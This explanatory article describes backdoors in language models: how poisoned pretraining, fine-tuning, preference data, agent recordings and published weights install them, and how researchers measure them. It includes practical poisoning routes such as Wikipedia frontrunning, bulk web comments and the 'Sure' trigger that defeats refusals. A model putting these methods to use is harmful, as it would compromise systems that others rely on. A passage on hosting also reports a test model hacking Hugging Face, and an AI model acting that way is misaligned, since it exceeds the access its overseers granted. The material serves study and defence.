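# Backdoors in pretrained language models: how poisoned training installs them, what restores ordinary ability, and whether they last

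## What is a backdoor in a language model?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. A language model is a program that continues text, and the trigger can be any feature of its input text, such as a phrase. Suppose a model normally answers English prompts in English but switches to German after a certain phrase. Without the phrase, its English is as good as ever, so someone who did not know the phrase could use the model for months without noticing the backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, built models with this switch. The language switch suits research because it is harmless and appears even in a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions.

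The word "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means code that an attacker embeds in a program to gain access, for instance through a password that nobody else knows (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*). The program works normally for everyone else. In a neural network, the hidden behaviour comes from the same weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that produce the model's ordinary answers, so there is usually no separate piece of code to look for. Training sets those weights, so an account of backdoors has to start with training.

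### How a developer builds a language model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers text, much of it from the web, cleans it, and trains the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B received the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model that had gone through later training gave only the name and the dates in office.

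Annealing is a late phase of pretraining in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, falls. Developers often switch to higher-quality data at the same time. Many now use the broader term "mid-training" for this part of the process. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, explain that developers make these changes because more web text adds little after trillions of tokens, and large adjustments risk disrupting a model that is already close to a good solution. The amount of annealing varies widely. They report that the small open model SmolLM2 spent 1 trillion of its 11 trillion tokens on annealing, while Llama 3 405B spent only the last 40 million of its 15 trillion. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports an annealing mixture with about 0.93 trillion tokens of fine-tuning material,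 including instruction-following, coding and safety examples. A recent base model may therefore have trained on a good deal of assistant-style text before developers start training it to be an assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or an agent that carries out tasks with tools. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model on example inputs paired with desired outputs. The model still learns to predict the next token, but on text formatted as questions and answers.

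The next stage is preference training. Each example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, so the model also learns which kind of answer to avoid. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the weights directly on these pairs. An older method first trains a second model to score answers as people would, then uses those scores in reinforcement learning.

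In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a model of human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

The Allen Institute for AI has published one such sequence in full. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens of selected material, and added another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the models can handle. They then applied SFT, DPO and RL, in that order. For the first version of the larger reasoning model, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

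The order of training matters for backdoors because it determines how much training follows the poisoned examples. Clean training is later training on data without poisoned examples, and a backdoor persists if it survives this training. Installing a backdoor can also damage a model's ordinary ability. A recovery stage is later training that restores it.

### Poisoning, backdoors and untriggered changes

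Poisoned data means training examples that someone has added or altered to teach the model a behaviour its developer does not want. That behaviour need not be a backdoor. Chen and colleagues point out that most earlier research on poisoning aimed to make a model worse overall. A developer who measures accuracy will probably notice such a decline. An attacker who installs a backdoor tries to preserve overall performance and change only how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

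Poisoning can also give a model a false or biased belief that needs no trigger. If enough training pages name the wrong inventor of a device, the model may repeat the error to anyone who brings up the subject. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction for safety behaviour. They call a change a backdoor if input conditions explicitly control it and the model otherwise behaves more or less normally. If the model instead refuses fewer harmful requests, or more harmless ones, across a broad range of inputs, they call it drift. One attack can produce both.

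Backdoors can be hard to distinguish from ordinary bias because triggers are not always fixed strings. Li and colleagues list single tokens, long templates, themes, cues that work across languages, and even numerical vectors in the layer where text enters the network. If a theme can be a trigger, a slanted opinion about one company resembles a backdoor triggered by the company's name. In practice, the slant is easier to discover than a backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase, because anyone who asks about the company will see it, whereas hardly anyone types an obscure phrase by accident.

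Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples because they require a change to the model itself. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that an honestly trained network gets it wrong. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) likens adversarial examples to bugs in a model that nobody tampered with.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

Four measures describe how reliably a backdoor works and how well it stays hidden. The table uses invented counts for the model that switches to German.

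| Measure | Inputs | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | With the trigger | Share on which the hidden behaviour appears | 190 of 200 answers in German: 95% |
| False-trigger rate | Without the trigger | Share on which the hidden behaviour appears | 3 of 1,000 answers in German: 0.3% |
| Clean accuracy | Without the trigger | Share on which the hidden behaviour does not appear | 997 of 1,000 answers in English: 99.7% |
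| Near-trigger accuracy | With a phrase that resembles the trigger | Share on which the hidden behaviour does not appear | 92 of 100 answers in English: 92% |

Attack success rate means little on its own, because a model that always writes German scores 100% without having a backdoor. Near-trigger accuracy measures how precisely a backdoor responds to its trigger. A backdoor that also responds to many similar phrases is easier to set off by accident. In the language-switching models that Souly and colleagues checked, both clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy remained high.

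"Clean accuracy" has two meanings. The table uses Souly and colleagues' definition, which is 100% minus the false-trigger rate. In research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, it means the share of ordinary inputs that the model sorts correctly. A language model could score 100% by the first definition and still have lost most of its ability to do arithmetic.

Somebody also has to decide whether the hidden behaviour has appeared. This is trivial for a classifier, whose output is a label, but free text has to be judged. Souly and colleagues trained models to drop their usual refusals after a trigger, then used another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to sort the answers into compliance and refusal. The resulting rates depend partly on how accurately GPT-4o sorted them.

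If a backdoor's attack success rate drops to zero after later training, the backdoor may be silenced, meaning it no longer shows in tests but can return, or erased, meaning the tests applied cannot bring it back. Measuring the rate once is not enough to distinguish the two.

Other measures concern the text as a whole. Perplexity expresses how unexpected a stretch of text is to a model. If the text has $N$ tokens, and the model gave the $i$-th of them probability $p_i$ in view of the tokens before it, then

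$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gave every token a probability of one in fifty would have a perplexity of 50. On ordinary human text, lower perplexity means better prediction, and a rise after poisoning is a sign of damage. Souly and colleagues instead measured the perplexity of generated text to test a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. They compared outputs with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as noticeable degradation. This measure works well for gibberish but poorly for subtler behaviours, because a fluent lie may not raise perplexity.

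For tasks with a checkable answer, such as programming, researchers often report Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out the simplest version. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

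If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts (Pass@32) is $1-0.99^{32}$, or about 27.5%. A damaged model that nearly always fails on its first attempt can therefore still have some of the ability being tested.

The figure holds for a single problem or a set of equally hard ones. If a model instead always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, its average success rate is again 1%, but its Pass@32 is also 1% because more attempts don't help. Researchers therefore compute Pass@k for each problem and average the results.

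They also have to estimate $p$ from a limited number of samples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, warns that putting the observed success rate into the simple formula gives values that are too low on average. The formula flattens as $p$ rises, so an overestimate of $p$ adds less than an equal underestimate takes away. The paper recommends generating $n$ samples, counting the $c$ correct ones, and calculating

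$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which is the chance that a random selection of $k$ from the $n$ samples contains at least one success. With one success in 100 samples, it gives 32% for Pass@32, where the simple formula would give 27.5%. Across many repetitions the higher and lower estimates average out to the true value. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the samples must be independent attempts at the same prompt. The calculation breaks down if someone treats the separate test cases of a single program as if they were attempts.

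### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

The usual checks on a new model include the trigger only by luck. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, and a backdoored model can pass every round because it behaves like any other model on ordinary inputs. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, a customer pays someone else to train a network and accepts it only if its accuracy on a private set of examples reaches an agreed level. The attacker therefore has to keep the network's ordinary accuracy high.

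Their first experiment shows how little such a test can reveal. They trained networks to read handwritten digits, but to misread one digit as another whenever a small mark appeared in a corner of the image. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. On unmarked images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and in some cases slightly below it. On marked images, the networks gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time.

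Guessing the trigger is not a realistic alternative, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a thousand trillion three-token sequences. A trigger can also be longer than three tokens, or not be a fixed sequence.

Researchers install backdoors on purpose mainly because they then know the trigger and can measure the backdoor before and after any attempt to find or remove it. In a model from an unknown source, a failed search could mean that there is no backdoor or that the search was poor. Researchers who poison their own models can also vary one condition at a time. For their main pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models that differed in size, amount of clean data, number of poisoned documents and random starting conditions. Gu and colleagues said they hoped to motivate tools for inspecting networks, comparable to those programmers use to verify and debug software.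 This method is limited because researchers can plant only the backdoors they have thought of, and a defence that works on those may fail against others.

### From image classifiers to language models

The digit experiment dates from August 2017. In the same work, Gu and colleagues trained networks that classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small sticker was attached. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker used in training, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues then retrained one of the backdoored networks on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Some of the backdoor survived this training for a new task, since the sticker lowered the network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, but lowered that of a network without a backdoor by only 2.5 points.

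In December 2017 Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker could install a backdoor with far less control. Their attacker knew nothing about the face-recognition system or its training data, and could only add some images to that data. About 50 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000 produced backdoors that worked more than 90% of the time. In one demonstration the trigger was a pair of reading glasses, which made the system identify different wearers as the same target person, while a different pair had no effect.

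Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, then put a backdoor into a text classifier, a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. With poisoned examples equal to 1% of the training data, a trigger sentence made the network label negative reviews as positive about 95% of the time, while its ordinary accuracy stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, put backdoors into pretrained language models of the kind that other people download and fine-tune.

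A backdoor in any of these systems could only make it assign a wrong label. A model that writes text, produces code or operates tools could have a much wider range of hidden behaviours, and it goes through more stages of training in which it could acquire one. By 2025 researchers had installed backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and pretraining, which took Souly and colleagues as few as 250 poisoned documents.

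## How can poisoned data or weights reach a model?

An attacker can get a backdoor into someone else's model by placing text where a developer will collect it for pretraining, by supplying examples for fine-tuning, or by publishing a backdoored model that others download and train further. An attacker who plants text on the web influences a tiny share of the training data and has to guess at the rest of the data and the training process, while one who publishes a model has trained it and can test the backdoor before release.

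### Public text collected for pretraining

Much pretraining text comes from pages that strangers can write or edit. Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways an attacker could be sure of getting material into a particular dataset.

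One attack that Carlini and colleagues describe, split-view poisoning, affects datasets that consist of a list of web addresses, as many image collections do, with a caption for each picture. Anyone who downloads the dataset gets whatever is at those addresses at the time, which may differ from what the people who compiled the list saw. Some website owners let their domain names lapse, and whoever buys one can put anything there. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, though the buyer could not have changed the captions.

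The other way, frontrunning, affects collections copied at predictable times. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a snapshot permanently keeps any bad edit that was live when the page was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who predicted those times could get altered text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

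Carlini and colleagues calculated the 6.5% figure from public records, without editing any articles. They worked out when each article had entered earlier snapshots and how long editors took to undo other people's changes over 18 months. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour. The estimate is cautious in allowing only one attempt per article and resolving uncertainty about timing against the attacker. However, it assumes that Wikipedia neither limits the number of edits nor blocks the attacker, and it uses the timing that worked best in hindsight. Carlini and colleagues expected limits and blocks to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%, so the figure describes how exposed the articles are more than what one person could change. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of those editions more exposed than the English one, with a median of 8.2%.

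Before publishing, they informed researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, who acknowledged the weakness. They proposed copying articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot so that trusted editors' corrections could be applied to it. By their estimate, lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia does not appear to have announced either change. In May 2025 several security agencies, including the US NSA and FBI, issued joint guidance on AI data. The guidance warns of both split-view poisoning and frontrunning, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*.

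The share of a training set that an attacker can poison this way depends on how much of it comes from Wikipedia. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) examined the training data for an early version of the open model OLMo. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that data, and they concluded that an attacker could poison a little under 0.3% of the total. This is an upper limit because it counts every word of an altered article as poison. In Dolma 3, the newer collection used to train Olmo 3, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents.

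The 0.067% figure comes from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), who therefore looked at the rest of the web. They imagined an attacker who posts comments in bulk on other people's websites, as spammers and propagandists already do, but in order to get them into language models' training data. They asked how many of these comments would remain after a developer had collected and cleaned the pages.

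Graf and colleagues simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and looked for comment sections. They replaced existing comments in their stored copies with short poisoned texts, then ran the pages through the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3. Each percentage below is a share of the pages that passed the previous step.

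| Step | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment remains when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, such as those for length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750. The filters removed most of the pages, but not because they detected the poison. Of the pages that reached the filters, 7.2% of those with their original comments passed them all, compared with 5.5% of those with poisoned comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. The filters assess each page as a whole, and a comment is a small part of it.

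Advertisements that outside companies insert into web pages did not get through, because the text that crawlers save does not include them. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a separate test, this rewriting removed the signal from backdoor poison meant to make a model produce gibberish or repeat its instructions, but it preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims in propaganda.

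Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to poison that many. They estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to poison 250 documents, the number that sufficed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attacker may need even more pages, because the simulated comments averaged fewer than 38 words, and a page with one such comment may teach a model less than a document written to poison it. Websites may also block automated posting in ways that a stored page does not show, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

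To test whether the comments change a model, Graf and colleagues trained small models, of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on set amounts of poison. The poisoned texts favoured one of two rival companies or brands and contained no trigger. With poison at 0.1% of the tokens, the largest base model preferred the favoured name in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the gap shrank to 2.6 percentage points, though 7.4 points remained in the smallest model.

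An attacker who poisons public text does not know which pages a crawler will collect or which will pass the filters. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot choose when the poison appears in training, does not know the model's design, and cannot influence its post-training. Website moderators, the organisation that crawls the web and the model's developer could each notice the poison, but a moderator sees only a few odd comments and a developer cannot read trillions of tokens.

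### Examples supplied for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and companies often check them by hand. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes pretraining the more practical target, although they accept that an attacker who reaches the fine-tuning data can do more with it.

However, people are checking agents' training data less often. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) describes how developers increasingly replace human demonstrations with automatic ones. A strong "teacher" model browses websites or uses tools, software records what it does, and a cheaper model trains on the recordings. An outside supplier could mix poisoned recordings in with good ones. The supplier would have full control over the poisoned recordings, but not over the rest of the dataset or the training. They would also need to know which actions the agent can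 take, which developers usually document.

An attacker may not have to supply data. If they control a website or tool that the teacher uses, they can plant instructions there that lead the teacher into a harmful action, which the developer's own software then records as a training example. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. The attacker has no access to the dataset and cannot be sure that the teacher will ever visit. In one of the researchers' simulations, the compromised environment produced 200 poisoned recordings out of about 4,000. Training on small numbers of poisoned demonstrations produced agents that leaked confidential user information with over 80% success when the trigger appeared. The researchers set the rate of contact themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often a real teacher would encounter such a page.

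The developer holds every recording and is best placed to notice something wrong, but sending data to an outside service may be part of one task and a leak in another. Boisvert and colleagues found that existing defences, including data screening, either failed to stop the attack or raised too many false alarms to be practical.

Some companies also let customers upload examples and fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. Li and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of access, in which the attacker is the customer. The attacker chooses the data, which the company can inspect, and sees only the resulting model's answers, not its weights.

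### Published weights

Many developers start from a model that someone else has published. An attacker who publishes such a model controls the data and all of the original training, and can check that the backdoor works before releasing the model. Boisvert and colleagues point out that the attacker cannot know what each adopter will train the model on afterwards, or for how long. The attack therefore depends on whether the backdoor survives this later training, which researchers have tested in models including base models for agents.

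Li and colleagues also describe attacks that spread a backdoor through an adapter rather than a complete model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that users add to a model to specialise it. The attacker uploads a backdoored adapter to a sharing site and waits for people to merge it into their own models.

The website that hosts the weights, or anyone who downloads them, could notice a problem, but ordinary tests reveal little without the trigger, and finding a backdoor by scanning the finished model is itself a research problem. The host can also be attacked. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a major site for sharing models, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Such a break-in need not change the hosted models, but it shows that users also depend on the host's security. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues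 at Microsoft warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) could both be used to hijack coding agents.

### Cases outside the laboratory

No public report appears to confirm that an attacker has trained a backdoor into a model that people then used, but several incidents in 2026 were similar enough to cause confusion.

One case involved ordinary malware. In late November a project called Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), two of the five had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights in the model file. The attacker had also altered the chat template, a small script that formats each prompt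 before the model receives it, so that the model's replies began with a command to run the program. The templates of the other three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed certain common words.

Those words worked much like a trigger. But the attacker had put the behaviour in the template, where anyone who opens the script can read it, and did not need to train the model. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face has since disabled the five models. A search for foreign programs and altered templates would not reveal a backdoor in the weights, so we can't tell from the scan whether any of the other models has one.

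False information that an AI system picks up from the web is a different problem from a backdoor. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to "poisoning" AI systems. Misinformation of this kind once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The error needed no secret trigger, and it may not have involved training, because AI search summaries usually draw on pages that the system looks up at the time of the search.

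In a demonstration in July, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned a model with published weights in about an hour for less than $100. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) and *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) both reported the experiment. It is evidence that an attack would be cheap, but not that anyone has carried one out.

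Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. One dataset contained a single such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements, and the other had none that looked malicious. The search covered only one method of attack, and only the time up to their study. Since backdoors are hard to notice, the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

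### Provenance and filtering

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has handled it. According to Alston & Bird's (2025) summary of the agencies' joint guidance, developers should require provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for all external datasets, and screen them for malicious or inaccurate material.

Dataset compilers can guard against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Downloaders then discard any file whose hash no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets they had studied adopted such hashes. The check also discards harmless files, because even resizing a picture changes its hash. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

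A hash also confirms only that a file has not changed since somebody vouched for it, and nobody has vouched for the pages in a general crawl of the web. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many sites, but an attacker could respond by poisoning more sites.

Zhang and colleagues expect content filters to catch some crude poison, such as gibberish, but to miss fluent English text that resembles ordinary writing. Stricter filters also remove legitimate text, including writing by marginalised groups. Graf and colleagues propose combining filtering with information about where text came from. A developer could treat comments separately from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare copies of a page over time and flag new additions. Website owners could require users to log in and limit how fast they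 post. Graf and colleagues did not measure how much poison these measures would stop.

A digital signature on published weights can confirm who released them and that nobody has altered them since. It does not help if the publisher is the attacker or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

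## How does training install a hidden behaviour?

Ordinary training is enough to install a backdoor. It adjusts the weights to make the desired outputs in the data more likely, and it handles poisoned examples like any others. If those examples pair a trigger with unusual behaviour while the rest of the data shows normal behaviour, the model can fit both by learning to behave unusually only when the trigger is present.

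### One loss for both kinds of example

The loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts its training data, and training lowers it. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, describe their fine-tuning data as a union of ordinary and poisoned sets. The usual next-token loss over such data is a sum of two terms:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{ord}}}\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{poi}}}\ln p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

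Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D_{\text{ord}}$ is the set of ordinary examples and $D_{\text{poi}}$ is the set of poisoned ones. In each example, $x$ is the input and $y$ is the desired output. The probability the model gives that output, $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and the tokens before it. An example adds nothing to the loss if the model gives the desired output a probability of 1, and adds more as that probability falls. Pretraining text isn't divided into inputs and outputs, so the model predicts every token, and $x$ is the text before that token.

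The training software adds the losses on clean and poisoned examples into a single sum, with no record of which examples are poisoned. After each batch, it works out how a small change in each weight would alter this total loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. Reducing the loss on clean examples can require the opposite weight changes from reducing the loss on poisoned ones, which affects how long a backdoor lasts.

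An invented example of the language switch shows why a conditional rule fits the data best. Suppose the training set has 900 ordinary questions with English answers and 100 questions containing the trigger, with German answers. For each answer, the table counts only the choice of language.

| What the model does | Loss on ordinary examples | Loss on poisoned examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives English a 99% chance on every input | 9 | 461 | 470 |
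| Gives German a 10% chance on every input | 95 | 230 | 325 |
| Gives German a 99% chance on every input | 4,145 | 1 | 4,146 |
| Gives German a 99% chance after the trigger and English a 99% chance otherwise | 9 | 1 | 10 |

A model that ignores the trigger cannot score below 325, while one that follows the rule can reach 10. Without the 900 ordinary examples, only the poisoned column would count. A model that always answered in German would then score 1, the same as a model with the rule, so training would not favour the rule. The ordinary examples keep the behaviour from spreading by penalising German wherever the trigger is absent.

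The table doesn't determine which feature of the input the model will use. Any feature that all the poisoned examples share and the ordinary ones lack would give the same low loss, so the model could use the whole trigger phrase, one word of it, or something broader.

### What happens without ordinary examples in the mix

In one experiment, Souly and colleagues nearly removed the ordinary examples. They took three checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each on a few batches of only poisoned documents. The models learned to switch to German after the trigger and still never switched on ordinary inputs, but they became less precise and sometimes switched after phrases that resembled the trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued training one of the models on clean data, its accuracy on these similar phrases quickly returned to almost 100%.

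The behaviour did not spread to every input, as it might have in the invented example, probably because these models had already trained on at least 35,000 batches of clean text and because the poisoned documents contained some ordinary English. The effect of leaving out ordinary examples therefore appeared only on inputs similar to the trigger, where earlier training had done little to teach the model to distinguish one odd phrase from another.

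Souly and colleagues also installed the language switch by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an already post-trained OpenAI model, on questions and answers. The same loss can therefore install the same conditional behaviour at either stage, although the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the setting.

### Poisoned instructions that affected other tasks

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in models that follow instructions, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned versions of T5, a Google language model, ranging from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The training data covered ten tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive or a comment was abusive. They added poisoned examples to five of these tasks to teach the models to treat any text that mentioned a certain name as positive or harmless.

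They then tested the models on 13 tasks that had not appeared in training, using negative texts with the name inserted. The 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 poisoned examples, misclassified 92.8% of these texts, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Because the tasks were new to the model, it could not have memorised their answers and must have learned an association with the name that applied across tasks.

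The labels in those 100 examples were wrong, and a careful reader could have noticed. Wan and colleagues also tried poisoned examples with correct labels. These were less effective, with a misclassification rate of 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400. Checking individual labels is a weak defence against such examples, because each label is correct and the association comes from the pattern across them.

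The models learned their ordinary tasks before they learned the backdoor. After two passes through the data, accuracy on ordinary examples was only 4.5% below its level after ten passes, but the misclassification rate was 21.4%, compared with 92.8% after ten. Wan and colleagues attribute this to poisoned examples being outliers. Once the model learns the common pattern, the loss on most of the data falls, and the exceptions account for more of the remaining loss.

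In a second experiment, the poisoned examples were meant to teach the models to answer any request containing the trigger by repeating the trigger. Accuracy on such requests fell sharply, even in tasks outside the training data, but the models often did not give the intended answer. Many answers were a single character or empty, and the average length was two characters, compared with 28 for the correct answers. The models had learned to give a short, useless reply when the trigger appeared, but had only partly learned which one. The behaviour spread less when all the poisoned examples came from two tasks. The trigger then lowered accuracy on unseen tasks by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point drop in a clean model.

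These models are small and old by current standards, and most of the tests required a label rather than a long answer. The experiments still showed that a poisoned association could carry over to tasks the poison did not cover.

### How a one-word reply can change later behaviour

In Wan and colleagues' first experiment, the poisoned examples showed the behaviour that the attacker wanted. Tan and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. They fine-tuned the open models Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each poisoned example combined a harmful request, which the original models had refused, with a trigger and the one-word reply "Sure". None of the training replies contained harmful content. The rest of the data was ordinary instructions and harmful requests that lacked the trigger and that the model refused.

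The number of poisoned examples ranged from 5 to 250 for the Llama models and up to 400 for GPT-3.5. Each model was then tested on harmful requests that were not in the training data. Between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, the share of triggered replies that began with "Sure" rose steeply to nearly 100%. Beyond about 50, the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to around 80% of triggered requests, compared with less than 15% of requests without the trigger. The curve was similar for the larger Llama model and for training sets of between 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

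GPT-3.5 also learned to reply "Sure", at about the same number of examples, but then stopped. Its attack success rate with the trigger, counting only harmful answers, stayed near zero. For answers that begin with "Sure", the chance of a harmful answer is a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{trigger}) = P(\text{"Sure"}\mid\text{trigger})\times P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{trigger, "Sure"}).$$

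Beyond the threshold, the first factor was close to 1 in all the models. The second was between 0.6 and 0.8 in the Llama models and about zero in GPT-3.5. The poisoned examples taught only the first step, and what the model did next depended on its earlier training.

Tan and colleagues call the word "Sure" a "behavioral gate". The model's own words become part of the text it continues, so opening with "Sure" affects everything after it. In ordinary text, someone who agrees to a request usually goes on to fulfil it. Li and colleagues describe research suggesting that safety training mainly constrains the first few tokens of an answer, so it may do little to stop the model from complying after that. If so, a backdoor that replaces the opening words of a refusal can expose abilities the model already had, without teaching it anything harmful.

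Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the harmful requests from the training data, so that the model learned to say "Sure" from harmless requests alone. The "Sure" reply became reliable after about 150 poisoned examples. The smaller Llama model then answered about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, against 5% without it. This increase supports the idea that agreeing makes a harmful answer more likely. But the rate was much lower than the 80% in the main experiment, so most of that result seems to depend on training the model to agree to harmful requests.

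The researchers did not look inside the models for a gate, and they relied on GPT-4o to judge which answers were harmful. They suggest that GPT-3.5 stopped after "Sure" because its safety training was stronger. But they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public, so the fine-tuning could also explain the difference.

The results without the trigger are consistent with the account of ordinary examples above. With few poisoned examples, the rate of "Sure" replies to prompts without the trigger varied considerably between runs. It fell close to zero by 50 to 100 poisoned examples. Tan and colleagues interpret this as temporary uncertainty about when to use the word. But their training sets with more poisoned examples also contained more refusals of prompts without the trigger, and those refusals may have caused much of the drop.

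### Preference data and direct edits

Poisoned fine-tuning examples give the model the exact text to produce after the trigger, whereas a poisoned preference pair only marks the unwanted answer as better when the trigger is present. DPO uses a different loss from the one above, but the model can still fit both ordinary and poisoned pairs by making its preference depend on the trigger.

When reinforcement learning relies on a separate scoring model, the poisoned pairs affect that model first. If it learns to give high scores to harmful answers after a trigger, reinforcement learning can teach the language model to give such answers, even though the language model never trains on the poisoned pairs. The language model must sometimes produce the unwanted behaviour before the scores can reinforce it. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr installed backdoors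 this way, and a benchmark in which Tingchen Fu and others found that attacks on preference training, including DPO, are feasible.

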